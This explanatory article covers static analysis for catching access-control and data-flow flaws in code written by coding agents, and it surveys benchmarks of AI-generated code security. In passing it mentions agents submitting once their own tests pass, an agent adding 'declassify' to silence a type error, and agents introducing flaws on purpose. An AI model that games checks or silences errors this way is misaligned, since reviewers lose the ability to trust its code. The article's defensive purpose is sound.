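If the lists are right and the analyser follows every call, this method finds every path that lacks a check. It can raise a false alarm if one setting turns the ownership check and the sending of the document on or off together, and the analyser doesn't track that setting.

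The lists are the weak point. Diff A introduces `to_pdf`, so if the list of protected operations predates the diff and contains only `fill`, the analyser reports no problem. Adding `db.get` to the list catches `export` but also causes a false alarm on `load`, which has to fetch a document to look up its owner. A better entry is "any use of a fetched document other than reading its owner". It covers `to_pdf` and any similar operation an agent adds later, but only someone who understands the service would think of it. FixMeUp, an early tool that inserts missing checks into web applications, relies on developers to mark the sensitive operations and their checks by hand. Other tools try to infer the intended rule from the rest of the code.

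Simple checklists have the same weakness. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026), from Vanta, a company that sells compliance software, first checked sixteen programs by two Claude models for four insecure acts and found none. The researchers suspected the list was at fault, so they read the code and added five kinds of flaw, including missing object-level authorization. In the same sixteen programs, they then found an address from which anyone could download files without logging in, another that returned every stored name and email address, and a debugging tool left switched on that let outsiders run their own code. Because the researchers extended the list after seeing the programs, the results are weak evidence of how common such flaws are, but they do show that a clean result from a short list means little.

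### When the check is the wrong one

Suppose the agent responds to the report on `export` by adding a check:

```
  export(req):
      doc = db.get(req.id)
+     if not logged_in(req.user): deny()
      return to_pdf(doc)
```

If the analyser counts a login test as a check, it now reports nothing, and Bob can still read Alice's documents. A stricter analyser could accept only a test that the user owns the document being returned. That would catch this case, but it would be wrong for a service in which colleagues share documents, and nothing in the code of `export` shows which kind of service this is. Duarte and colleagues make the same point about a function that returns any invoice to any logged-in user, which is a serious flaw if invoices are private but correct if they are shared.

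Duarte and colleagues tested how much this matters on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 real applications. Semgrep and another widely used analyser, CodeQL, found none of them. Semgrep produced 6,398 findings, of which only 66 were in the right place. A language model with up to 200 steps to explore each application found 3 flaws, and usually ended the search itself before using all its steps. The same model found 19 when used in the researchers' system, ABSENTIA, which first lists every route (an address to which users can send requests). The model then examines the routes one at a time, working out what each is supposed to guarantee and looking for a request that would break that guarantee.

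The zeros are for the rules that come with CodeQL and Semgrep, which aren't specific to any particular application. The study didn't test these tools with rules that describe a team's own protected operations and checks. They would presumably do better with such rules, at least on flaws where a check is missing altogether. ABSENTIA's results are useful but far from fully reliable. A second model confirmed only 51% of its findings. For two of the 19 flaws, ABSENTIA still reported the problem after the developers had fixed it. Of the 11 flaws it missed, three were on routes it never listed and eight were on routes it listed but judged wrongly. Its answers also vary between runs. On eight of the smaller applications, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only 50% turned up in all five runs.

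### Permissions in agent-built applications

People probably wrote most of those 25 applications. The best evidence on code written by agents comes from Deng and colleagues. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI wrote at least 90% of the commits and of the lines, and audited a random 200 of those that were live on the internet. Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports. The researchers merged duplicates, tried harmless attacks on the live sites and had two people review what remained, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the 200 applications, 91% had at least one vulnerability, and broken access control was among the main types. One application, a healthcare platform, exposed a large amount of customer information. Like the Vibe Security Radar, the study has no human-written code for comparison.

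Two companies that sell scanners give more detail on how the checks fail, though their numbers deserve some caution because each used its own product to find the flaws. DryRun Security had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a web application and an online game, with no security instructions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (March 2026) reports 143 security issues in total, with at least one in 26 of the 30 diffs. All three agents produced access-control flaws in both applications.

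In all three versions of the game, the agents wrote authentication middleware, which is code that runs before each request and checks who sent it. They connected it correctly for ordinary web requests but not for WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so that the server and the player can exchange messages quickly. This is a failure of complete mediation. The path analysis above would find it if someone had listed the WebSocket handler as an entry point. A reviewer who reads the middleware and finds it correct would probably miss it.

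The other company, Theori, looked at whether such flaws become more common as applications grow. In July 2026 it published *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* under the name of its scanner, Xint. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small applications, each either a link shortener from a careful specification or a message board from a casual request. The 28th was a large content management system that AI had rewritten to make it more secure. Removing duplicates reduced the scanner's 8,827 detections to 513, and verification reduced them to 434. Authorization flaws, mostly access to other users' records, made up 11% of the findings in the small applications (22 of 196) and 28% in the large one (66 of 238).

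Theori concludes that models handle object-level authorization well in small applications but apply it inconsistently in large ones. This is plausible because an ownership test is easy to write once, but a large application needs the right test in hundreds of places. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, says in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that models still struggle with flaws that require understanding the whole system.

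The evidence for the trend is thin, though. There is only one large application, and unlike the others, it is a rewrite. The percentages also depend on what else the scanner found, because they are shares of all findings. The small applications had many resource-exhaustion flaws, which let an attacker overload the server. Excluding those flaws narrows the gap to about 18% versus 31%. It is also unclear what "verified" means, because Xint describes the 434 findings as proven exploitable in one place and as "not exploit-proven" in another.

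In both companies' studies, a typical failure is that the right check exists but some part of the program bypasses it. One remedy is to make the check impossible to bypass. If the document service adopts the rule that only `load` may call `db.get`, diff A breaks the rule, and a simple text search can detect that. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the rule concerns only the program's text. A person still has to make sure that `load` contains the right check, but only has to do so in one place. Frameworks, the ready-made foundations of most web applications, can offer the same kind of protection by applying checks by default. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) ran 33 exploit tests on the applications that the two agents built and concluded that the scores mostly reflected the framework.

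## Data flow: which data may reach which operations

With diff B merged, `download` still checks that Bob owns the document he asks for, so a search for missing checks reports nothing. The problem is the theme name, which passes from Bob's request through two functions and becomes part of a file path. An analyser has to follow the theme name through the code to find the problem.

Data flow can violate integrity or confidentiality. It violates integrity when untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation, as Bob's theme name does. It violates confidentiality when a secret reaches someone who shouldn't know it, for example if text from Alice's document ends up in an error message that Bob sees. Similar methods work for both, because an analyser can track where untrusted input goes in the same way that it tracks where secrets go.

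### Taint analysis by hand

Taint analysis, the usual method for the integrity question, needs lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. A source is a place where untrusted data enters the program, a sink is an operation that could do harm if an attacker controlled its input, and a sanitizer is a function that makes data safe for a sink. In the document service, `req.id` and `req.theme` are sources because the sender controls them, but `req.user` is not a source. The sink is `read_file`, and the sanitizer is `clean`.

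The analyser marks every value as tainted or untainted, according to four rules:

- Data from a source is tainted, and a constant in the program's text is untainted.
- A value keeps its mark when the program assigns it to a variable, passes it to a function or returns it.
- A value that the program computes from several others is tainted if any of them is.
- The result of a sanitizer is untainted.

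If a tainted value reaches a sink, the analyser reports it. Following the theme name through the service gives:

```
                                   before diff B    after diff B
download:       req.theme          tainted          tainted
render:         theme              tainted          tainted
template_path:  theme              tainted          tainted
template_path:  clean(theme)       untainted        (line removed)
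template_path:  returned path      untainted        tainted
render:         read_file(...)     no report        REPORT
```

The same analysis doesn't find diff A, because a document number from the request reaches `db.get` in both `download` and `export`, and only the ownership check distinguishes them. A team therefore needs both taint analysis and a search for missing checks.

The analyser treats the result of `clean` as safe because `clean` is on the list, without testing whether it works. A function that makes data safe for one sink may not make it safe for another. If an agent replaced `clean` with a function that makes text safe to display on a web page, the dots and slashes in `../private/keys` would remain. More precise analysers keep a separate mark for each kind of danger.

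Taint analysis can also raise false alarms. Suppose `template_path` compares the theme with a fixed list of names and calls `deny` if the theme isn't on the list. The code is safe, but the comparison doesn't change the theme, so the theme stays tainted unless the analyser treats the comparison as a sanitizer.

### Explicit and implicit flows

In all of these cases, data moves by assignment or through function calls. This is an explicit flow. In an implicit flow, the program branches on a piece of data, and what it does next reveals something about that data. The code that answers requests for other people's documents can be shortened to two lines:

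```
reply = "not found"
if exists == 1: reply = "denied"
```

Suppose the analyser treats `exists` as a secret source and `reply` as a sink, because Bob sees `reply`. Both values the program assigns to `reply` are constants, so the analyser never marks `reply` as tainted and reports nothing, even though Bob learns whether the document exists.

An analysis has to cover the branch the program didn't take as well as the one it took. Suppose a tool watches the program run and marks `reply` only when it is assigned inside a branch on a secret. If `exists` is 0, the second assignment never happens and `reply` stays unmarked, yet "not found" reveals that there is no such document.

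For integrity, ignoring implicit flows is usually reasonable. If the service contains the line `if theme == "dark": path = "templates/dark"`, Bob's input influences the path, but he can only choose among paths that the programmer wrote. The exception is code that copies a string by branching on each character and appending a matching constant. Programmers rarely have a reason to write this, but someone could use it to hide a flow from a taint analyser. A single branch on a secret is often enough to cause a leak, so confidentiality needs a stricter method.

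### A type system for secrets

A security type system gives each variable a label, such as public or secret, and rejects a program if information could flow from a secret variable to a public one, much as an ordinary type system rejects a program that divides a number by a word. The labels have an order, written public ⊑ secret, and information may only flow upwards. A constant is public, and any other expression has the highest label among its variables. An assignment passes if the label of the value is no higher than the label of the variable.

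That takes care of explicit flows. Implicit flows need a rule for conditionals:

```
e : ℓ        S₁ : ℓ cmd        S₂ : ℓ cmd
------------------------------------------
      if e then S₁ else S₂ : ℓ cmd
```

The statement below the line holds if everything above the line holds. `e : ℓ` means that the condition e has label ℓ, and `S : ℓ cmd` means that the command S assigns only to variables with label ℓ or higher. The branches of a conditional may therefore change only variables that are at least as secret as its condition.

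In the two-line program, the condition `exists == 1` is secret, so neither branch may assign to a public variable. The missing `else` branch does nothing, but `reply = "denied"` assigns to a public variable, so the type system rejects the program. Labelling `reply` as secret would satisfy the rule, but then the service couldn't send it to Bob.

In 1996, Dennis Volpano, Geoffrey Smith and Cynthia Irvine proved for a small programming language that every program that passes such a system satisfies noninterference. The check is also quick because it uses each line's labels instead of comparing two runs.

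The price is that it rejects some harmless programs, such as these two:

```
if exists == 1: reply = "not found"
else:           reply = "not found"
```

```
reply = exists
reply = "not found"
```

Bob learns nothing from either program, and self-composition would accept both. The type system rejects them because it checks only the variables' labels, not their values. More elaborate type systems let a variable's label change from one line to the next, so they accept the second program but still reject the first. Programmers can usually rewrite harmless code so that it passes. It is harder to decide how to handle a program that has to reveal something about a secret.

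### Stating what may be released

A password check is the standard example:

```
login(guess):
    if guess == password: reply = "welcome"
    else:                 reply = "wrong password"
```

The reply depends on the password, so this program violates noninterference, as would any working login. Strict noninterference is too strong here. The program needs an exception, called declassification, that lets it release a particular piece of secret information on purpose.

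There are two possible replies, so each attempt reveals at most one bit. For a four-digit code, a wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities. But if Bob can guess as often as he likes, he will find the code in at most 10,000 attempts. Whoever writes the exception therefore has to decide what answer the program may release and how often.

An analyser can make the exception exact by changing which runs it compares. Noninterference compares runs that start with the same public data. A relaxed version compares only those that also agree on the fact the program may release, which here is whether the guess matches the password. `login` passes this test because two runs that agree on the guess and on whether it matches give the same reply. A program that replied with the first letter of the password would fail, because two passwords can both differ from the guess and start with different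 letters.

The programmer marks the release, for example by writing `if declassify(guess == password)`, and the type system treats the marked expression as public. No analyser can decide by itself whether a release is legitimate, because the code may look just like a leak. An agent can also misuse the marker by adding `declassify` to silence the error when the type system rejects its diff. A text search will find every new marker, and a reviewer should treat each one like a change to the access policy.

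### Code the analyser does not read

The document service calls `read_file`, `db.get` and `to_pdf` but doesn't define them. They come from libraries, which may be much larger than the program itself, and whose source code may not be available. Analysers usually rely on library models, which are descriptions of how a library call passes data on. "The path given to `read_file` is a sink" is already a simple library model. Another might look like this, with an arrow from each argument that can influence the result:

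```
join_path(a, b):    a → result,   b → result
```

Suppose the agent had written diff B with this function, which joins two parts of a path:

```
template_path(theme):
    return join_path("templates", theme)
```

Bob can still send `../private/keys`. With the model above, the analyser marks the path as tainted and reports it. If `join_path` has no model, the analyser usually assumes that the call doesn't pass taint to its result. It then treats the path as untainted and reports nothing, and the bug goes into production.

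A partial model has the same effect. If the model covers only the folder and omits `b → result`, the analyser stops tracking the theme at the same point. A partial model is probably harder to notice than a missing one, because `join_path` is on the list and appears to be covered.

The opposite default assumes that an unknown call passes taint from any of its arguments to its result. This would catch the bug but also cause false alarms. The result of `length(theme)` would be tainted, for example, although Bob can't do much harm with a number. This default would also miss some flows, because a call like `builder.add(theme)` may return nothing and store the theme inside `builder`, where a later call retrieves it.

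An analyser's models of sanitizers can also be wrong. For example, it might list a library function as making paths safe when the function only deletes each `../` in a single pass through the string. If an attacker sends `....//private/keys`, the function deletes the `../` in the middle and leaves `../private/keys`. The analyser reports nothing because the string went through a listed sanitizer.

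When an analyser is sound "under its stated assumptions", those assumptions include its library models. Each new library that a coding agent brings in may add calls that nobody has modelled. Large deployed analysers such as Facebook's Zoncolan also depend on lists of sources and sinks, which people write by hand or, increasingly, infer with language models. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for generated code, uses separate rules for every flaw it tests, because general-purpose rules often raise false alarms and miss bugs unless they are adapted to the project.

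### How often models write these flaws

The longest-running test of generated code comes from Veracode (2026), a company that sells a static analyser and has published results since July 2025. In October 2026 it tested 18 models in Python, C#, JavaScript and Java on four weaknesses. Three are data-flow flaws:

- SQL injection lets text from a user become part of a database command.
- Cross-site scripting lets text from a user run as a program in another person's browser. The document service would have this flaw if `fill` copied a document into a web page without making its text safe to display.
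- Log injection lets a user forge entries in a program's log, for example by sending a theme name that contains a line break followed by a fake entry.

The remaining weakness is the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. On average, models completed 62% of tasks securely, up from 56% in July. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol led with 73%.

Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the test's 80 tasks, five for each combination of language and weakness. In each task, the model receives a single function in which a comment replaces part of the code. For example, the comment may be an instruction to fetch the table row that matches a user's number. The comment doesn't mention security, and both a secure and an insecure completion would work. Veracode's scanner then checks whether the result contains the weakness.

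The averages for each weakness differ enormously. The July rates below are from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026):

| Weakness | Secure in July 2026 | Secure in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky cryptography | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% |

Veracode attributes the overall gain mainly to cross-site scripting, but the three-point rise in these averages is too small to explain it. Each weakness makes up a quarter of the tasks, so that rise would lift the overall rate by less than one point. The four October rates also average about 50%, while the overall rate of 62% is the average of the 18 models on the October leaderboard. The breakdown by weakness therefore probably covers a larger group that includes older models. Cross-site scripting may still explain much of the progress among the newest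 models. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 60% of the tasks, compared with 50% for its predecessor.

It is also unclear how much of the rise from 56% to 62% is real progress. Veracode describes the 56% as an average over more than 100 models and four rounds of testing, so the two figures cover different models. Qwen 3.7-Max, which was on both the July and October leaderboards, scored 50% both times. The "record" of 73% is one point above the 72% that GPT-5 Mini scored in October 2025, a difference of less than one task out of 80.

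Avoiding log injection in a real program takes data-flow reasoning across several functions, where Veracode says models "continue to stall". But each task in Veracode's test shows the model only one function, so it can't find out where the data came from, however well it reasons. A model doesn't need to know this to avoid SQL injection, because database queries can be written in a way that is safe whether or not the input is tainted. A model could still pass the log-injection tasks by sanitizing everything it logs, and the low scores show that most models don't do this by default. The scores don't measure whether a model that could read the whole program would trace the data correctly.

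Tests like this are good for comparing how different models tend to write code under the same conditions, but small differences in their results mean little. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-point gain over its predecessor in Python amounts to three tasks out of 20. The scanner's mistakes can also raise or lower a model's score. Veracode didn't review the results by hand because it chose weaknesses that its scanner detects accurately. It also doesn't test whether the code works, although it found in a small sample that code rarely passed by leaving out the requested operation.

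Veracode also sells code scanning. Its October announcement recommends a mid-tier model plus Veracode scanning over a top model with no verification, but reports no test of that combination. This commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, but they cover raw models working on single functions, as Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) acknowledges. Coding agents can also read other files and run the code they write.

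### Tests in real code bases

Lian and colleagues built a benchmark that gives models more context. They took 40 real projects with published vulnerabilities, removed the vulnerable code and asked models to write a replacement, supplying related files from the same project. Another 80 tasks are variants with changed names or structure, so that a model can't just recall the original. CodeQL or a similar analyser, using the rules written for that flaw, then checks whether the new code raises fewer alarms than the old.

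None of the 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier, reached 50 out of 100 for security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best overall score. It got 92 for code that fits into the project and passes basic checks, but only 47 for security. Path traversal, the flaw in diff B, was the hardest of the four weaknesses. The benchmark includes only flaws that static analysis had already detected, so it doesn't measure how models do on other flaws.

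*DualGauge* (2025) found that putting a model inside an agent, which can try out its code and correct it, did not reliably help when the agent had only a specification to work from. Agents tended to write their own tests and submit once those passed. The paper doesn't extend this finding to existing code bases, where an agent has other code and real tests to learn from.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents in that setting on 186 features from open-source Python projects. The first version of each feature had contained a vulnerability that was later fixed. They removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again, without mentioning security. The best combination, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the features, but only 11.8% of its solutions were secure, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.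 Telling the agent which type of weakness to avoid improved security but reduced the share of working solutions by 7 percentage points.

Newer models produce working code much more often. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) contains 450 tasks built from 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages. For each vulnerability, an agent has to fill in missing functions in one task, write whole files in another, and rebuild a large part of the project in a third. Six agents passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of them.

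The security experts who built this benchmark found that many existing tests searched the source code for particular words, so a solution could sometimes pass just by adding the right comment. They rewrote the tests so that each one carries out a real attack on the running program. These tests avoid a scanner's false alarms, but code that passes them may still be vulnerable to attacks they don't include.

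Five models appear in both this benchmark and Veracode's October results: GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8-Max, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. They scored between 58% and 70% on Veracode's tasks, but none exceeded 24.7% on Wu and colleagues' tasks, which are much larger, cover 24 types of weakness instead of four, and count as passed only if the code also works. Wu and colleagues' tasks are also deliberately hard, as most come from public vulnerabilities that the researchers ranked by difficulty, favoring large projects and long fixes. Every task in this benchmark and in Zhao and colleagues' comes from a place where existing code was vulnerable, so the results don't show how often agents write vulnerable code in everyday work, or whether people would do better.

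Passing functional tests is very weak evidence of security, and giving an agent more steps doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never avoided weaknesses that depend on a policy nobody had stated. Similarly, a model can't determine from one function which paths are legitimate in a particular application, so Veracode left path manipulation out of its test.

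## Compositional analysis: judging a program from its parts

To find the flaw in diff B, an analyser has to connect `download`, `render` and `template_path`. It can do this by following each call into the called function, as a person would when tracing the theme by hand. This works for four functions, but the work multiplies in larger programs. If a program has 20 layers of functions and each function calls the one below it twice, the analyser reads the bottom function more than half a million times.

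Checking each function by itself takes much less computation, but it misses too many bugs. In 2017, Facebook looked at several categories of bugs that its engineers had fixed. In three of those categories, including security issues, more than half of the bugs involved more than one function.

A compositional analysis computes its result for a program from its results for the program's parts. It analyzes each function once and uses the resulting summary at every call to that function. Its designer has to decide how to summarize a function and how to combine the summaries.

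A description can be brief because it only has to cover the property being checked. Taint analysis needs to track whether text from `theme` can end up in the result of `template_path`, but not what the text is. An analyser's abstract domain is the set of descriptions it can use. If the descriptions are too coarse, the analyser raises false alarms, and if they are too detailed, it takes too long.

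### Summaries for the document service

The standard algorithm has three steps:

1. Work out which functions each function calls, and sort the functions so that callees come before their callers.
2. Go through the functions in this order and compute a summary of each from its own code. At each call, use the callee's summary instead of its code.
3. If some functions call each other in a circle, no such order exists for them. Give each of them an empty summary, then repeat step 2 for the whole group until no summary changes.

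In the document service, one possible order is `template_path`, `load`, `render`, `download`. A taint summary lists the parameters that can influence the result or reach a sink. The analyser also needs library models. Here, `clean` and `db.get` pass on no taint, the path given to `read_file` is a sink, and `fill` passes taint from both of its arguments to its result. The summaries are:

```
                        before diff B     after diff B
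template_path(theme)    (no flows)        theme → result
load(user, id)          (no flows)        (no flows)
render(doc, theme)      doc → result      doc → result

theme → read_file
download(req)           (no flows)        req.theme → read_file   REPORT
```

After diff B, `template_path` returns text that contains the theme, so its summary is `theme → result`. `render` passes its own `theme` to `template_path` and the result to `read_file`, so the theme reaches the sink. `download` passes `req.theme` to `render`, so the analyser replaces `theme` with `req.theme` in that flow. The analyser reports a violation because `req.theme` is a source.

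The flow in `render` is not a bug by itself. If another function calls `render(doc, "plain")`, the analyser applies the same summary, finds that only a constant reaches `read_file`, and reports nothing. One summary is enough for all callers because it covers every possible argument.

Recursive functions, which call themselves, need the third step. Suppose an agent adds a function that returns whichever of two themes is available:

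```
choose(a, b):
    if available(a): return a
    return choose(b, a)
```

(It runs forever if neither is available, but that doesn't affect the example.) The analyser starts with an empty summary and improves it in rounds:

```
round 0    (no flows)
round 1    a → result
round 2    a → result,  b → result
round 3    a → result,  b → result     no change, so stop
```

In round 1, the analyser finds only that the function can return `a`. In round 2, it applies this summary to the inner call, where `b` is the first argument, and finds that `b` can reach the result too. Stopping after round 1 would have missed this flow.

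The process must end because each round can only add flows, and there are only two to add. Some summaries have no such limit. If a function adds one character to a string each time it calls itself, a summary that records the maximum length grows from 1 to 2 to 3 and so on without end. Widening solves this by replacing the growing value with a cruder one, such as "any length". This loses some precision but guarantees that the analysis ends.

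### Working out what a function needs

For some properties, a summary must also include what a function needs to run safely. In C, for example, a program that writes to an invalid memory address may crash or let an attacker take control. Infer, an analyser that Facebook uses on its mobile apps and C++ services, looks for errors like this. It works out what each function needs from the function's own code, without looking at its callers.

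Infer is based on separation logic. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true afterwards. The formula `x ↦ 5` means that there is a memory cell at address x and it contains 5, and `x ↦ –` means that the cell contains something. A star joins descriptions of separate parts of memory, so `x ↦ 5 * y ↦ 5` describes two different cells. The most important rule is the frame rule:

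```
     {P} C {Q}
-------------------
 {P * F} C {Q * F}
```

If C needs only the memory that P describes, it works the same way with additional memory F and leaves F unchanged. This keeps summaries short because they can leave out every cell the function doesn't touch.

The frame rule doesn't explain how to combine two summaries that don't match. As Zilberstein, Saliling and Silva (2024), in *Outcome Separation Logic*, explain, Infer does this with bi-abduction. Suppose C₁ leaves memory in the state Q₁, and C₂ needs P₂. Bi-abduction looks for a missing part M, also known as the anti-frame, and a leftover part F, the frame, such that Q₁ * M implies P₂ * F. The two summaries then combine into one:

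```
{P₁} C₁ {Q₁}     Q₁ * M ⊨ P₂ * F     {P₂} C₂ {Q₂}
--------------------------------------------------
            {P₁ * M}  C₁; C₂  {Q₂ * F}
```

For example, suppose `reset(x, z)` sets two cells to 0, and `copy(x, y)` copies the contents of one cell to another. A new function calls the first and then the second:

```
summary of reset:    {x ↦ – * z ↦ –}   reset(x, z)   {x ↦ 0 * z ↦ 0}
summary of copy:     {x ↦ a * y ↦ –}   copy(x, y)    {x ↦ a * y ↦ a}

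available after reset:    x ↦ 0 * z ↦ 0
needed before copy:       x ↦ a * y ↦ –      (so a is 0)
missing, M:               y ↦ –
left over, F:             z ↦ 0

combined:   {x ↦ – * z ↦ – * y ↦ –}
                reset(x, z); copy(x, y)
            {x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0 * z ↦ 0}
```

The analyser has found that the new function needs a valid cell at y, although neither its callers nor a programmer supplied this information. Without rereading the code of `reset` or `copy`, it has also found that z still contains 0 at the end.

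Infer found a real bug this way in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One of the library's functions normally returns the address of a time, but sometimes returns null, which is not a valid address. The null comes from another function several calls further down. The calling code reads from the returned address without checking for null. Infer's summary of the first function includes null as a possible result, so Infer could detect the error at the call from the summary alone, even though the full path to the error has 61 steps.

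The same approach could work for permissions. `to_pdf` needs a document whose owner matches the user, and `load` supplies one. In diff A, `export` calls `to_pdf` without calling `load`, so the ownership check is missing. If `export` were an internal helper, the analyser could add "needs a checked document" to `export`'s summary and leave the check to its callers. But requests reach `export` directly, so no caller can do the check, and the analyser should report a violation.

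### From proving programs safe to finding real bugs

Infer grew out of research on proving that programs have no memory errors. But when a proof fails, there may still be no bug. Zilberstein and colleagues give a two-line example, in which `malloc` requests memory and returns null if it gets none:

```
x = malloc()
*x = 1          # write 1 to address x
```

An analyser can prove that afterwards either x points to a cell containing 1, or the program has failed because x was null. That statement would still be true if `malloc` never returned null, because a postcondition has to cover every outcome that can happen but may also include outcomes that can't.

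Incorrectness logic, which Peter O'Hearn published in 2019, reverses this requirement. Every outcome the analyser lists must be reachable by some run, but the analyser doesn't have to list every reachable outcome. Pulse, a newer analysis within Infer, uses this logic. Ayoun, Lööw and colleagues (2027) distinguish the two approaches in *Compositional Symbolic Execution à la Carte*. An over-approximate analysis covers every behaviour of the program, so it misses no bugs. An under-approximate analysis covers only real behaviours, so every bug it finds is real. An exact analysis does both.

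Under-approximation lets an analyser skip paths when it runs short of time, because the bugs it finds on the remaining paths are still real. This suits a tool that comments on large numbers of diffs, since developers soon ignore false alarms. But a skipped path may contain a bug, which is a serious limitation if a coding agent might introduce flaws on purpose.

Proof tools and bug-finders can't simply share summaries. A summary written for proofs may include impossible outcomes, which could lead a bug-finder to report bugs that never occur, while one written for bug-finding may omit outcomes, so a proof that relied on it could be wrong. Zilberstein and colleagues propose a logic that can list several outcomes and guarantee that each is reachable. A bug-finder can reuse summaries from a full proof in this logic, and can replace outcomes irrelevant to the bug with a placeholder that allows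 anything.

### Zoncolan and Symmaries

Facebook's Zoncolan applies taint summaries to the company's website code, which is more than 100 million lines long. One flaw it prevents is much like diff B. A page for adding someone to a group took a member number from the request and used it to build the address a form would be sent to. An attacker could supply `../../users/delete_user/` instead of a number, and the form would delete the user's account.

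Zoncolan first builds a graph that links each function to its possible callers, then uses it to schedule the work so that different processor cores can analyse independent functions in parallel. It repeats the analysis of groups of recursive functions until it finds no new flows, and uses widening to make sure that this ends. In 2019, Zoncolan could analyse the whole code base in under 30 minutes on a 24-core server. That is at least 2,300 lines per second per core, which is possible only because it visits each function just a few times.

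*Symmaries* (Khakpour and Berthier, 2025) describes a tool of the same name for the harder task of covering implicit as well as explicit flows in Java programs. The tool's summary of each method (Java's term for a function) has two parts. The guard gives the conditions under which a call is secure, and the effect describes how the call changes the secrecy of data and which variables may lead to the same object. For example, the guard of a method that writes to a file requires the data, the positions and the file object to be public, and the call to be outside any branch that depends on a secret.

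Symmaries finds a guard by working backwards from the bad states, in which a secret is about to reach a public output or a call is about to violate the guard of the method being called. It finds every starting condition that could lead to one of these states, and the guard excludes those conditions. Khakpour and Berthier prove that a method satisfies noninterference whenever its guard holds, although it may still leak information by running forever.

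Symmaries produced summaries for 99.99% of the roughly 35,000 methods in eight open-source applications. The reported average is 26 milliseconds per method, but the reported totals for the eight applications work out to about 64 milliseconds. Most methods took less than 2 milliseconds, and the slowest took about 9 seconds. The largest application, with about 220,000 bytecode instructions, took 90 minutes on a desktop computer, so Symmaries is far slower than Zoncolan. But it doesn't yet run in parallel, and it offers a much stronger guarantee.

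In a test of Symmaries on 2,502 methods from Java's standard library, 98.5% of the guards were precise, meaning no stricter than necessary, when the analysis used a simple model of memory. Surprisingly, only 83.5% were precise with a more detailed model, mainly because the analysis ran out of time or memory on 258 methods. Symmaries allows calls to a method it has skipped only where no secret is involved, and this restriction carries over to the method's callers, their callers and so on. Without the skipped methods and everything that depends on them, precision was 99%. So one function that the analyser can't handle may make the summaries of many others stricter than necessary.

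### Does the cost grow linearly?

People often claim that the running time of compositional analysis grows linearly with the amount of code, because the analyser reads each function only a few times and functions don't get longer as programs grow. This argument assumes that summaries stay small, that the analyser can determine which function each call runs, and that it has all the code.

Jones and Ramsay (2020), in *Intensional Datatype Refinement*, examine the assumption about size. If each function in a chain calls the one before it twice, and the analyser copies the callee's summary for each call, then each summary is twice as long as the last. If the first contains one fact, the thirty-first contains more than a billion. They point out that even analyses that avoid this copying typically produce summaries that grow with the square of the program's size.

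Basic taint summaries don't have this problem. In a program with ten kinds of sink, a function with three parameters has at most 33 possible flows, however large the program is, because each parameter has 11 possible destinations (the result and the ten kinds of sink). But developers also want to know how the data reached the sink and under what conditions, and an analyser that stores all of this information may produce much larger summaries.

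Jones and Ramsay designed an analysis whose running time is guaranteed to grow no faster than linearly with program size. It checks Haskell programs for cases the programmer forgot to handle, so it isn't a security tool, but its method is instructive. After analysing a function, it keeps only the facts about the function's interface (its inputs and outputs), and Jones and Ramsay prove that this loses nothing important. A file often had more than 10,000 variables to track, while an interface typically had fewer than 20. The guarantee holds only if data types stay below a fixed size, because the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the largest type.

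In the measurements for Symmaries, analysis time doesn't rise linearly with the number of methods. Apache RocketMQ has about twice as many methods as Apache BookKeeper (13,694 versus 6,527) but took about seven times as long to analyse. BookKeeper has 41% more methods than Apache Kerby but took only 25% longer. A small number of difficult methods probably affects analysis time more than the size of the program does.

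### When the analyser cannot follow a call

Many calls use dynamic dispatch, where the function that runs depends on the kind of object. If letters and spreadsheets each have their own version of `to_pdf`, the call `doc.to_pdf()` could run either one. Zoncolan considers every function that such a call could run. Symmaries merges the functions' summaries, so a call is secure only if it satisfies all their guards, and its effect includes all their effects. This avoids missing bugs, but if one version out of fifty is dangerous, every call that could run it looks dangerous. The choice of version can also reveal a secret, for example if Bob isn't supposed to know whether a document is a letter or a spreadsheet. Symmaries therefore treats a call with several possible targets as a branch on the object.

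A callback is a function that the program passes to another function, which then calls it. Suppose an agent writes a helper that measures how long an operation takes:

```
timed(action, x):
    start_clock()
    result = action(x)
    stop_clock()
    return result
```

The analyser can't summarise the callee first, because `action` could be any function. The call `timed(clean, theme)` is harmless, but `timed(read_file, theme)` is not. The analyser can compute a separate summary of `timed` for each function the program passes to it, or it can leave a gap in the summary, "plus whatever `action` does with x", and fill it at each call. Both approaches add work, and they can add a great deal when callbacks receive other callbacks.

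Callbacks also mean the analyser rarely has a complete program. In most web applications, a framework calls functions like `download` when a request arrives, so the application's own code never calls them. An analyser that starts from the main program and follows calls would not reach them. Symmaries avoids this problem by summarising every method for all possible callers, but someone still has to decide which of the resulting guards might be violated by real requests.

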